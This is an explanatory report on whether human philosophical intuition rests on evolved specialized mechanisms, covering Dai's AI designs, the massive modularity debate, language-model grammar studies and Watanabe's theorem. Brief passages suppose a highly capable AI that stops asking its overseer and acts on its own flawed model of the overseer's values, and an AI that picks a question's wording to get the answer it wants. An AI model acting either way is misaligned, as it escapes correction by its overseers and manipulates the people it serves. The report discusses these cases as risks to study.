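# Does human philosophical judgment rest on specialized evolved mechanisms that an AI must replicate?

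## The claim and where it came from

Philosophers test their theories partly by intuition. If a theory of ethics or knowledge implies something about a particular case that strikes people as plainly wrong, they count that against the theory. In population ethics, for example, some otherwise attractive principles imply that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many who meet it feel sure that any theory that implies it is mistaken. They usually feel sure before they have an argument, which raises the question of what produced the judgment.

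One answer comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. On this view, the mind contains many specialized mechanisms that each evolved to handle a problem ancestral humans faced, and philosophical judgment draws on them. If so, an AI without those mechanisms might reason flawlessly and still arrive at a philosophy that people would reject, or miss truths that people can see. Someone raised a version of this worry in a short forum comment in 2013. The comment conflates several claims that could be true or false independently.

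### Some terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes intuitions as mental states in which a proposition seems true, as it seems true to most people that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. Many psychologists prefer a simpler account, on which an intuition is a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from other beliefs. This second account excludes cases where someone rejects a premise of a paradox but it still seems true, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after they have been measured. In this report, an intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning and seems true, even if the person ends up disbelieving it. Intuitions in this sense could come from evolution, upbringing or a real grasp of moral truth.

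Philosophers also sometimes overrule their intuitions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith describes them as giving intuitions real but limited weight. They move back and forth between judgments about cases and explicit principles, he says, hoping to reach a "reflective equilibrium" where the two fit together. An AI that had only people's first reactions would therefore lack a good part of what philosophers do.

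A domain-specific mechanism is a mental process that works on one kind of content, such as faces or social exchange. A domain-general mechanism, such as logical inference or general learning, works on any content. Psychologists call a specialized mechanism a module, but they use the word in two senses. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is fast, automatic and unable to draw on the person's other beliefs. Evolutionary psychologists mostly use the word more loosely, for any mechanism with a specialized function, and this report does the same. Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists largely of evolved modules, including the parts that reason and form beliefs.

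Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to answer philosophical questions properly. Philosophical competence is skill at answering such questions and telling good answers from bad.

### Dai's three designs

The 2013 comment answered a post by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had turned to decision theory and then metaphilosophy. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai asked how to build an AI that could take charge of the far future without wasting most of the future's potential value. Such an AI would have to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, which is a question in moral philosophy. Moral philosophy seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI would also need sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, because otherwise it might repeat the same mistakes forever. Dai saw three ways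 to handle these open problems and thought a real design might combine them.

In the design Dai called normative AI, people solve all the philosophical problems first and code in the solutions. Philosophers have made slow progress on some of these problems over centuries, and the builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI could meet. Dai could name a few, such as what an agent should do when someone can copy it, but had no way of listing the rest.

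A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, without its builders learning what "doing philosophy" consists of. Dai objected that people can hardly test or debug what they do not understand. Such an AI also seemed to need superhuman power before it could get any philosophical answers, which would rule out a safe trial and leave it unclear what would keep the AI harmless until then. One participant in the thread replied that the humans in the box could be emulations, detailed computer simulations of particular brains, which people would develop and test by ordinary means. The AI would only have to protect the emulations and act on what they eventually decided. Dai accepted that this differed from the proposal criticized in the post, but expected cruder brain-inspired AI to arrive before faithful emulations.

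A white-box metaphilosophical AI runs an algorithm for doing philosophy, which its builders can write because they understand what philosophy is. Dai thought this might be the most promising of the designs, though his reason was rather weak. Few people had tried it, so nobody had shown it to be superhumanly hard. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is a later attempt along similar lines, and proposes to begin by formalizing the mental procedures people use to divide a subject into useful concepts.

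Dai also mentioned, in parentheses, that any superintelligence might become philosophical without special effort from its builders, but saw no way to be confident of this in advance. This possibility is the direct alternative to the claim about evolved mechanisms, and much of the later evidence bears on which is closer to the truth.

### The argument in the reply

The commenter doubted that a white-box design was possible and used the repugnant conclusion as an example. It broke no rule of logic, the commenter argued, but people judged it morally wrong and then looked for a consistent way to avoid it. They rejected it because of values they could not fully state, and a programmer cannot write unstated values into an algorithm whose job is to discover them. The commenter thought other branches of philosophy worked the same way. Decision theorists start with a sense of what "winning" is and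 look for a formalism to fit it, and epistemologists start with standards for the kind of truth they want. In support, the commenter cited Satosi Watanabe's theorem that any classification presupposes a ranking of which properties matter. The white-box design would then become a mixture of the other two designs, since its builders would have to either know human values already or use the minds that hold them.

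That much requires no view about evolution. The evolutionary part came from a review article that the commenter happened to be reading the same day, Confer, Easton and colleagues' *Evolutionary Psychology* (2010), which argues against a general-purpose human rationality. The review draws no moral about philosophy or AI. The commenter drew one, and it comes to this:

1. People have no domain-general rationality. Specialized learning and reasoning mechanisms do their inferring for them.
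2. Each mechanism evolved for some purpose and draws the inferences that served that purpose, so each carries a value.
3. Human philosophy is the joint product of these value-laden mechanisms.
4. So an AI will not develop a philosophy that people would approve of "unless its reasoning mechanisms also embody the same values."

The second premise uses "value" ambiguously. What a mechanism evolved to do can differ from what its owner cares about. People who use contraception defeat the purpose for which sexual desire evolved, and few of them see that as an objection. So even a complete list of evolutionary purposes would not be a list of human values, and which philosophy people approve of depends on their values.

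The comment asserts the third premise without support. The premise may be true, but a mechanism for avoiding spoiled food could be highly specialized and still contribute nothing to epistemology. It has to be shown, case by case, that such mechanisms contribute to philosophical judgment.

The largest gap in the argument is a missing premise. The three stated premises describe the history and make-up of one species, but the conclusion covers every AI that anyone might build. It follows only if no other process would produce the same judgments, which the commenter never states. The conclusion as worded is also weaker than it first appears, because it requires only the same values, and an AI might conceivably have those without the human mechanisms.

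The commenter was more hopeful about what to do, suggesting that researchers could work out which learning mechanisms people have and what each evolved for, then build mechanisms that draw similar inferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later announced a paper by its research associate Kaj Sotala, written for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. It proposes a related plan for concepts such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define exactly. The paper reviews evidence that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and suggests that an AI using similar rules might learn similar concepts. Sotala's post about the paper, *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, lists "evolutionary vestiges in cognition" among the major challenges, along with the dependence of human thought on having a body and the social nature of concepts. A small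 set of rules would make the engineering easier, but it would be hard to reconcile with the view that the mind is made of many separate specialized mechanisms.

### Origin, necessity and standard

The first question about the argument is whether specialized evolved mechanisms produce people's philosophical judgments. This is a question for psychology, and the answer may be a matter of degree. In the discussion under Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, argued that the cortex learns everything from vision to physics with the same general algorithm and that specialized abilities develop through experience. Sotala granted that the evidence for a common algorithm was good. But people also seem to have a specialized capacity for understanding other people, weaker in some autistic people, and evolution would probably have tuned even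 a common algorithm toward the tasks that mattered to our ancestors. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats the dispute as mainly about how much domain-specific information is in the genome and how much a person learns in a lifetime. Finding a specialized mechanism in an adult therefore does not show that the mechanism evolved, since people also acquire specialized skills, such as reading, by learning.

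Even if human philosophical judgment rests on specialized evolved mechanisms, an AI might reach the same judgments by a different process, just as a child and a pocket calculator get the same sums in different ways. *Concept Safety* explores the possibility that there is one best way to organize a given body of data for a given task, so that humans and AIs would arrive at similar concepts by different routes. Cannell's example was that the first stage of the visual cortex breaks images down into small oriented edge patterns, and machine vision systems trained on natural images usually learn much the same patterns. Sotala pointed out that the hypothesis also assumes that the same organization is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that human brains have come close to it. Sotala expected that they had not done so for tasks as recent in evolutionary terms as abstract mathematics.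 Philosophy is surely just as recent, so convergence in vision is weak evidence of convergence in philosophy.

In the 2013 thread, one participant argued that a person trying to satisfy a human overseer's philosophical judgment can consult their own, whereas an AI without that ability would have to build a model of the overseer from nothing, which seemed to require superhuman ability. The other asked the first to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views, and suggested that a human could serve the alien's values nearly as well as their own. The first agreed that this could work while the human was no smarter than the alien, as long as the human was cautious and asked frequent questions. But a much more capable servant might come to trust its own model of the alien, stop asking, and act on a version of the alien's philosophy that was subtly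 and disastrously wrong. On this account, an AI's lack of the human mechanisms matters most when nobody can check its answers.

Whether that is a problem depends on whether the standard for a good answer is correct philosophy, meaning true answers, or endorsed philosophy, meaning answers that people would accept on reflection. The 2013 argument uses the second standard, since it is about philosophy that we would approve of. Carlsmith uses it too, and calls the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection "human-like" because at least some of it, especially ethics, may depend on contingent facts about human psychology. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people may still want an AI to extend it the way they would. Different people might also extend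 it differently, so anyone using this standard has to say whose endorsement counts. In a reply to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one commenter went further and doubted that there is any right way to do philosophy.

If correct answers do exist, the evolved mechanisms are not necessarily the best way to find them. They might help people see the truth, or they might distort it, in which case an AI without them would have the advantage. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) describes Carl Shulman's plan to allow for this possibility by building several superintelligences that form beliefs by different processes. They would be tested on questions with checkable answers, and the one that does best would then be asked the philosophical questions whose answers can't be checked. The plan relies on skill carrying over from the first kind of question to the second.

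Carlsmith also distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it, which the 2013 argument does not. For example, an AI might know how people would judge the repugnant conclusion but give that knowledge no weight. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the ability by default.

### How an AI might come by human judgment

The comment proposed building an AI with processes that work like the human ones. This would be a partial white box, because the builders would have to understand the human mechanisms well enough to reproduce them but would not need a general theory of what makes philosophy good. The AI would presumably reproduce human errors as well.

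Learning the judgments means training an AI to give the verdicts that people give, by whatever internal process works. Dai explained why this might fail in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and change in ways that affect how they will propose and evaluate next time. Machine learning might capture the evaluating reasonably well, but Dai thought there were too few examples to learn the proposing from, and nobody can observe the inner changes. A trained model could therefore match people on every question anyone has tried but diverge from them over a long inquiry. Dai added that its builders would have no good way to rule this out without first understanding how people do philosophy.

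The remaining option is for the AI to consult people, leaving the judgment to humans or emulations of them. Dai's black-box design does this, as does Dai's later suggestion of putting researchers and philosophers in a safe, productive environment with no time pressure and letting them decide what to delegate. Consultation makes it less pressing to know whether an AI must replicate the human mechanisms, since those mechanisms stay in use. But it has limits. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence trying to determine whether some way of dealing with people counts as manipulation. The case may be too complicated to explain to a human. Or the AI may foresee that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, and then choosing the wording raises the same question about manipulation.

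### What would test the argument

The premise that people lack a general rationality rests on an argument that a general-purpose mind could not work and on card-selection experiments in which people seem to reason better about some subjects than others. Watanabe's theorem is relevant to the next premise, that inference involves values, because it concerns what any learner must bring to its data before it can generalize. Studies of infants can help show where some of the concepts philosophers rely on come from, by testing whether concepts such as object and number appear too early for much learning to explain them.

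Testing the premise that philosophy itself comes from such mechanisms requires evidence about philosophical judgments. Psychologists have collected some evidence on when people credit others with knowledge and when they see purpose in nature. Research on moral judgment, including the reaction to the repugnant conclusion, tests both this premise and the one about values. The most direct test of the unstated premise, that no other process would do, is how AI systems now answer philosophical questions, since those systems did not evolve. Proposals for giving an AI human-like judgment test the commenter's remedy, and anyone making such a proposal has to decide whether the aim is correct philosophy or endorsed philosophy.

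## The argument that a general-purpose mind could not work

The first premise of the 2013 comment, that people have no domain-general rationality, came from Confer and colleagues. They drew heavily on *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who argue that a mind made only of general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. Most facts about human psychology are weak evidence of what other minds must be like, but this argument might be stronger evidence, because some of its reasons would apply to any system that faced the same problems, including an AI. If those reasons held up, they would partly support the premise missing from the comment, that no other process would do.

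### Where Fodor drew the line

The modern debate began with Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor thought that perception and language comprehension were modular, and listed nine features typical of modules, including speed and automatic operation. Encapsulation came to matter most. An encapsulated module cannot use everything the person knows. For example, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal, because the visual system has no access to the measurement.

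Fodor thought that reasoning and forming beliefs worked differently. When a detective decides who committed a crime, a fact about train timetables or soil chemistry could matter, and no one can say in advance which facts will. How good a theory looks also depends on how well it fits with everything else the detective believes. An encapsulated system couldn't think like this, so Fodor assigned such thinking to non-modular "central systems", to which philosophy plainly belongs. He doubted that cognitive science would explain these systems any time soon.

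According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor limited modules to the systems for perception and language, while later theorists such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers think the whole mind is modular. To hold this view, they had to loosen the definition of a module, which no longer had to be encapsulated. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, describes the modules that evolutionary psychologists have in mind as innate computational mechanisms that all normal people share and that natural selection shaped for particular kinds of problem.

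### The engineering argument

Cosmides and Tooby argue that different problems often need different solutions, and that a device that has to solve several of them ends up as a compromise: "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none." The body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because a monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but stand up and look in the grass for a snake. With a single call, listeners would not know which to do. Our ancestors had to find food, choose mates, raise children and avoid incest, and a mechanism for choosing food would work badly for choosing a mate.

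Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, has a related argument about how complex things evolve, which is usually by adding special-purpose parts to what is already there. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, sets out a later version in steps:

1. Evolution builds biological systems a little at a time.
2. Complex systems that arise in this way need a massively modular organization.
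3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is massively modular.

The second step is based on the idea that selection can improve one part of an animal without harming the rest only if the parts are fairly independent. This idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that complex systems evolve as hierarchies of nearly separable parts.

Both arguments give some reason to expect a mind with parts, but much less reason to expect one part for each subject matter. The heart is a specialized organ, but the blood it pumps is as useful for running as for digestion. In the same way, a mind could have separable parts for memory, attention and planning that each worked on any topic. Villena similarly objects that near-separability doesn't imply that a part handles only one kind of information. According to *Structural flaws* (2008), a modular design isn't necessarily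 the best one, the best design does not always evolve, and the reasoning is too weak to support the kind of modularity Carruthers wants, even if he offers it as merely probable.

Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, reply that whether specialists beat generalists depends on how much the environment varies and how harmful different mistakes are. There is evidence that early humans lived through large changes in climate and social surroundings, which would have favored animals that could learn something new within a lifetime. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, likewise treat domain-general mechanisms as fallible but powerful tools for getting what an animal needs in conditions its ancestors never met. Selection can't prepare for a particular problem that hasn't happened yet, as Cosmides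 and Tooby point out, but if new problems kept arising, a capacity to cope with novelty could evolve.

Natural selection also reuses old parts. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Woodward and Cowie think the brain contains many parts reused in this way, so nobody can infer a list of mechanisms from a list of problems. It also isn't clear how to count the problems, since choosing a mate could be one problem or twenty. Carruthers accepts some of this and expects many modules to be clumsy assemblies that share parts. He is probably right, but such modules are hard to distinguish from a general system that does several jobs.

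### Success, and what nobody can observe

According to the argument from error, a general learner that learns by trial and error needs a standard for telling when it has gone wrong. Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single standard tracks reproductive success across all areas of life. Suppose a general learner somehow discovers that sex with relatives is harmful. If it generalizes and avoids relatives altogether, it makes a different mistake, because helping relatives is one way genes spread. Trade needs another standard, since the error there is giving something and getting nothing back. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that there must be as many specialized mechanisms as there are areas with incompatible standards of success.

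The argument from error doesn't quite work as stated, because a single standard covers all these cases: how many copies of an individual's genes end up in later generations. Cosmides and Tooby use this standard themselves to classify the errors. But no individual can observe that number, so the argument relies on another of theirs, about what a learner can find out in one lifetime.

The argument adapts Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" claim that children end up knowing more about grammar than they could have worked out from what they hear. Cosmides and Tooby apply the same reasoning to kinship. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread only if it roughly follows the rule C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. If helping costs a woman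 4 units of reproductive success, selection favors her helping her brother only when he gains more than 8. By the same logic, it favors her brother pressing for help whenever he gains more than 2, and their mother urging it whenever he gains more than 4. The woman could not learn her own rule from experience or teaching, because she never sees the long-run results of her choices and the people best placed to teach her have evolved to teach her the wrong rule. Natural selection could still produce the right one, because those long-run results determined which tendencies spread over thousands of generations.

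This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, but a motive that responds to some visible sign of kinship would be enough, without a special way of reasoning about kin. Confer and colleagues describe such a case. The longer people lived with someone of the opposite sex in childhood, the less attracted they are to that person. This holds even when living together is a misleading sign of kinship, as it was for unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim.

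Confer and colleagues aim similar arguments at "domain-general rationality" as an explanation of jealousy. They cite an analysis of 72 studies in which men, compared with women, gave more weight to a partner's sexual infidelity and less to emotional infidelity. Critics had suggested that both sexes were simply reasoning about how to keep what was theirs. Confer and colleagues have four objections:

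- Nobody used general rationality to predict the difference. People brought it in afterwards.
- A man who finds his wife in bed with someone else becomes enraged at once, without working through the options.
- Men could hardly learn the link between infidelity and uncertain paternity, since infidelity is secret and a child's lack of resemblance shows up months or years later.
- What is rational varies with circumstances. A risk that makes reproductive sense for a man with no prospects makes none for a father of three.

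The last objection conflates two meanings of "rational": acting in ways that spread one's genes and pursuing one's own aims well. Even when reproduction is the only standard, the best action can differ from person to person, just as a doctor who cares only about health prescribes different drugs to different patients. A better point, from the discussion of jealousy, is that reasoning alone can't explain why men care about paternity in the first place. But that point is about where motives come from, and a general reasoner could have evolved desires. The 2013 comment's argument requires evolved mechanisms that make people's inferences, whereas Confer and colleagues make a much better case that such mechanisms supply people's desires. Those desires could still shape philosophy, especially ethics, but not in the way the comment proposed.

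An AI does not need to follow Hamilton's rule, but it faces the same general difficulty, because nobody gets a signal showing whether the repugnant conclusion is true. A learner without such a signal has to get its standard for what counts as an error from somewhere else, such as built-in inclinations or other people's verdicts.

### Counting the plans

The argument from combinatorial explosion is that a truly general system has to consider every alternative it can define, and the alternatives multiply faster than it can check them. Suppose a hunter plans ten steps ahead and has 20 options at each step. There are 20¹⁰ possible plans, or about 10¹³. At a million plans a second, checking them all would take almost four months.

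If a filter discards all but two options at each step before the checking starts, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans remain, and checking them takes about a thousandth of a second. Even a filter that leaves five options cuts the time to about ten seconds. But if a filter keeps the right option 95 percent of the time at each step, the best plan survives all ten steps only about 60 percent of the time.

Cosmides and Tooby are right that a system with no idea of what is relevant would be stuck, but their argument doesn't show where that idea must come from. They define a domain-general system as one that has no content to guide it. A system could start that way and then learn which options to ignore.

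The game-playing program AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a historical example. It started with the rules of chess and no knowledge of good play. It played tens of millions of games against itself to train a neural network to estimate which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, a leading program whose method of evaluating positions came largely from human experts. AlphaZero won their 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Trained from scratch for each game with the same method, it also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi.

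AlphaZero disproves the claim that only an evolved filter could handle the combinatorial explosion, but it doesn't show that people learn their filters. AlphaZero had exact rules, a clear result at the end of each game, and the chance to lose millions of times without harm, whereas an ancestral human who misjudged a leopard would usually have died. Population ethics also involves a vast number of possible principles and arguments, but unlike chess, it has no final result that shows which ones to discard.

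Carruthers gives a more formal version of the explosion argument. He argues that the mind works by computation and that a process that had to search all of a person's beliefs would be far too slow, so the mind must consist largely of processes that search only a few. He adds that nearly everyone in AI assumes a modular design and that large neural networks have succeeded mostly at recognizing patterns. That was a fair description of AI in the early 2000s, but large language models have since shown that one general training method can produce competence in subjects from law to mathematics. Parts of such a network may well become specialized, but they would do so through training.

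Carruthers later conceded, in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), that research on simple rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for modules, at least as philosophers usually understand them. A rule that uses only a few pieces of information is fast even if it could, in principle, use any. Villena explains that Carruthers responds by weakening the idea of encapsulation, so that most of what a person knows doesn't affect a given process while it runs, but no particular belief is off limits. This avoids the explosion, but such a process could easily be a general reasoner that limits how much it considers.

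### Innate knowledge without modules

Samuels accepts for the sake of argument that people need innate, specialized structure, but still rejects massive modularity. In what Samuels calls the library model, people inherit bodies of knowledge about various subjects, and a general-purpose reasoning system uses them. Perception and language might still be modular, but reasoning and belief formation would not be.

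The model answers each of the arguments. A general reasoner could be born knowing what counts as a mistake in sex, helping and trade, and knowing Hamilton's rule or something close to it. It could also be born knowing which options are worth considering, which would prevent the combinatorial explosion. Samuels thinks Cosmides and Tooby use "domain-general" to mean both that a mechanism works on many subjects and that it starts out knowing nothing about any of them. Their arguments against a blank slate don't count against a general reasoner with plenty of innate knowledge. Their own conclusion comes close to allowing such a reasoner, since it includes mechanisms that are specialized only in the representations they use.

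Evidence that favors modules over the library is surprisingly hard to find. The best candidates come from people who lack one ability but have others. Many autistic people find it hard to predict where someone with a false belief will look for an object, even if their general intelligence is normal. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often causes intellectual disability, usually pass the same test. That looks like a module for understanding minds that is damaged in autism and spared in Williams syndrome. But Samuels replies that what is damaged or spared might equally be a body of knowledge. People with Williams syndrome also fail some harder tests of understanding minds, as one would expect if their knowledge were intact and their general reasoning weak. A damaged module would explain these results too, so they don't show which account is right.

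If human judgment is special because of its mechanisms, the builders of an AI might have to reproduce them, but if it is special because of the information it uses, an AI could in principle acquire that information another way, provided that people's words and behavior reveal enough of it.

Woodward and Cowie go further than Samuels and doubt that the innate element has to be knowledge. A poverty-of-the-stimulus argument shows that learning needs some constraint beyond the evidence, but it doesn't show what kind. Newborns, for example, tend to look at things that roughly resemble a face, and find it rewarding. These tendencies are too crude to let them recognize anyone, but they give the brain a lot of practice with faces, from which it might build something that works much like a module. The brain's outer layer is also flexible enough that, in people blind from birth, areas that normally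 process vision take part in reading Braille.

Carruthers thinks that learned modules of this kind face a serious difficulty, because children everywhere develop abilities such as understanding other minds on a similar timetable, despite wide differences in experience and general intelligence. This is a reasonable objection to a learner with no constraints. It has less force against Woodward and Cowie's account, because the crude biases and stages of brain growth they propose would also be common to all children.

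### Thought that draws on everything

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor rejected all four of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments and raised his own objection. Much human thinking is inference to the best explanation, in which a person compares possible explanations and picks the one that makes most sense overall. The choice depends on context, and potentially on everything the person believes, but a module has access to only a little of this information. Fodor concluded that massive modularity is false. He also concluded that the standard computational theory of mind is in trouble, because computations operate on the local form of each representation and don't take the whole set of beliefs into account.

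Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, replies that the system as a whole might be sensitive to context even if none of its parts is. Someone who wakes to find the street wet would normally infer that it rained. But if today is the first of the month, and the city washes the street on that day, remembering this may block the inference. Sperber suggests that many modules are ready to run but there aren't enough mental resources for all of them, so the resources go to processing the most salient information, without a higher reasoner having to manage the process.

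The suggestion is ingenious, but we would still need to explain why street-washing is salient on this morning and not on others. In a hard case, the relevant fact may be one that seemed unimportant. Sperber admits that the idea is vague and claims only that Fodor hasn't ruled it out. In *Evolutionary psychology versus Fodor* (2007), Frankenhuis and Ploeger take a similar view of the wider dispute and conclude that Fodor dismissed Cosmides and Tooby's arguments too easily.

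Woodward and Cowie argue that modules must either pass their results along a fixed chain, which is too rigid for the decisions people actually make, or feed them to a further module that weighs them all and chooses what to do. That module would need access to almost everything, so it would in effect be Fodor's central system. They admit that they can't explain how people make such decisions either.

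Carruthers proposes that language combines the outputs of different modules by joining them in a single sentence. He cites navigation experiments as support. Rats that have lost their bearings in a rectangular room search for food by the room's shape and ignore obvious clues such as a patterned wall, as do young children. Adults use both, but they relied on shape alone when they had to repeat speech aloud during the task. Repeating a complicated rhythm didn't have this effect. The result fits the proposal well, but the task was simple, and the result doesn't show how language would pick out what is relevant in a long argument.

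This dispute bears directly on the 2013 comment, because reflective equilibrium is an extreme case of thought that draws on everything a person believes. A philosopher may give up a principle of ethics because of a puzzle about personal identity. If Fodor is right, philosophy depends on the least modular part of the mind. But if Sperber is right, a philosopher's judgment depends on which considerations happen to stand out, and evolution could have strongly influenced which ones do, even if no mechanism evolved for philosophy.

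### What survives on a loose definition

Some of this disagreement is about words. The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides describe the mind at different levels. They said critics think of modules at the level of a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, and so ask what information reaches this central self. Evolutionary psychologists describe the functions that parts of the mind carry out, and at that level there is no central self. On this view, massive modularity follows almost trivially from evolution, since every complex mechanism that evolved has a function.

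Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that many people on both sides use "module" to mean a mechanism that handles a narrow range of information. Evolutionary theory doesn't establish whether the mind consists mostly of such mechanisms, which is an empirical question. Intelligence researchers find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a general ability. That finding needs an explanation whatever "module" means, and Egeland suggests testing the competing views by what they predict about such findings.

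Others prefer a loose definition. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) defines modules by functional specialization, and Carruthers starts from the everyday idea of a separable working part, like the tape deck in a hi-fi. The engineering argument and the argument about how complex things evolve both still hold on this definition, because they were always arguments for separable parts. The arguments from error and from the poverty of the stimulus still give reason to think that people inherit some motives, knowledge or biases. The explosion argument still gives reason to think that any capable mind needs a way to ignore most of its options.

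But the loose definition also allows domain-general reasoning, which the 2013 comment denied. Carruthers describes a simple module for practical reasoning that takes the strongest current desire and looks for an action that would satisfy it. It accepts beliefs about anything, but he still counts it as a module because it does so little with them. Sperber says the same of a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and concludes that q. Both modules apply domain-general rules of inference. A mind could therefore be massively modular in the loose sense and still have a general capacity for reasoning. In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers describes the mind as massively but not wholly modular.

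### Grammar as a test case

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument began with grammar. Chomsky's best-known example concerns English questions. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule fails on "The man who is tall is happy", which it turns into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children don't seem to make this mistake. Chomsky argued that they rarely hear sentences that would correct it, so they must be born expecting rules that depend on how words group into phrases rather than on word order. People can now test part of this argument by building artificial learners.

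A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text, and its builders give it no rules of grammar. Large models write grammatical English, but they are trained on far more words than any child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits training to either 10 million or 100 million words, since a child hears fewer than 100 million by about the age of 13. One of its tests uses pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The best models of the first year did so for more than four in five pairs. Across the competition's tests, they did better than some models trained on trillions of words.

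This is good evidence that a general learner can acquire much of English grammar from a human amount of text. It is weaker evidence about children, who know most of their grammar long before the age of 13 and don't hear Wikipedia articles, which were part of the models' training text. *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (Yedetore and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter test, training networks only on transcripts of speech to children and examining how they formed questions. The networks learned the statistics of the language well, but on the crucial sentences their behavior fitted the rule about word order better than the correct rule about phrases, so Chomsky's prediction was right for this example and these networks.

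Chomsky and his allies also object that language models would learn "impossible languages", with rules that no human language has, just as easily as real ones, and so provide no evidence about the human capacity for language. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English, for example by shuffling the words or by putting a marker for the verb exactly four words after it, and trained a small model on each version. The model learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. It had no built-in grammar, so it must have had some other bias towards languages like English. Part of the result is unsurprising, since shuffling destroys patterns that any learner would use. The counting rule is a more informative test, and the difference there was smaller.

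In 2025 researchers disagreed about how far this result extends. Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?*, tested 12 languages and found that the model could mostly tell a real language from its altered versions, but didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. They concluded that its biases are similar to human ones but weaker. Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases the model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. They took this to show that language models lack the innate biases that shape human languages. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had both worked on the 2024 study, took a middle position. They think language models show that a gradual learner without explicit rules can acquire complex grammatical structure, but don't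 replace theories of grammar.

These positions are closer than they sound. A learner can reach the right judgments about English without having the biases that shape human languages. The impossible-language experiments test whether models and children share those biases, while BabyLM tests whether models reach many of the same judgments. The BabyLM result matters more for the claim about philosophy, because it shows that an AI can acquire many human intuitions about which sentences sound right without copying the mechanism that produces them in people. But intuitions about population ethics may be harder to learn this way, because people argue about the subject much less often than they produce grammatical sentences, and they agree about it much less than they do about grammar.

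## The ugly duckling theorem and why every learner needs a bias

The 2013 comment's claim that classification and inference require values is based on a theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 and named after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling. It shows that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, unless some properties count for more than others. Unlike the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the theorem holds even for someone who knows every fact about the birds.

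### Two swans and a duckling

Suppose the world contains only three birds: swan A, swan B and a duckling. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a bird, such as "is white". If we count predicates that are true of the same birds as one predicate, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates, since a predicate can be either true or false of each bird. Two birds match on a predicate if it is true of both or of neither.

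| Predicate true of | Do A and B match? | Do A and the duckling match? | Do B and the duckling match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bird | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A only | No | No | Yes |
| B only | No | Yes | No |
| The duckling only | Yes | No | No |
| A and B ("white") | Yes | No | No |
| A and the duckling | No | Yes | No |
| B and the duckling | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every pair matches on exactly four predicates, so no pair is more alike than another. In general, with n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects match on half of them. Among 20 birds, any two match on 524,288 of the 1,048,576 predicates.

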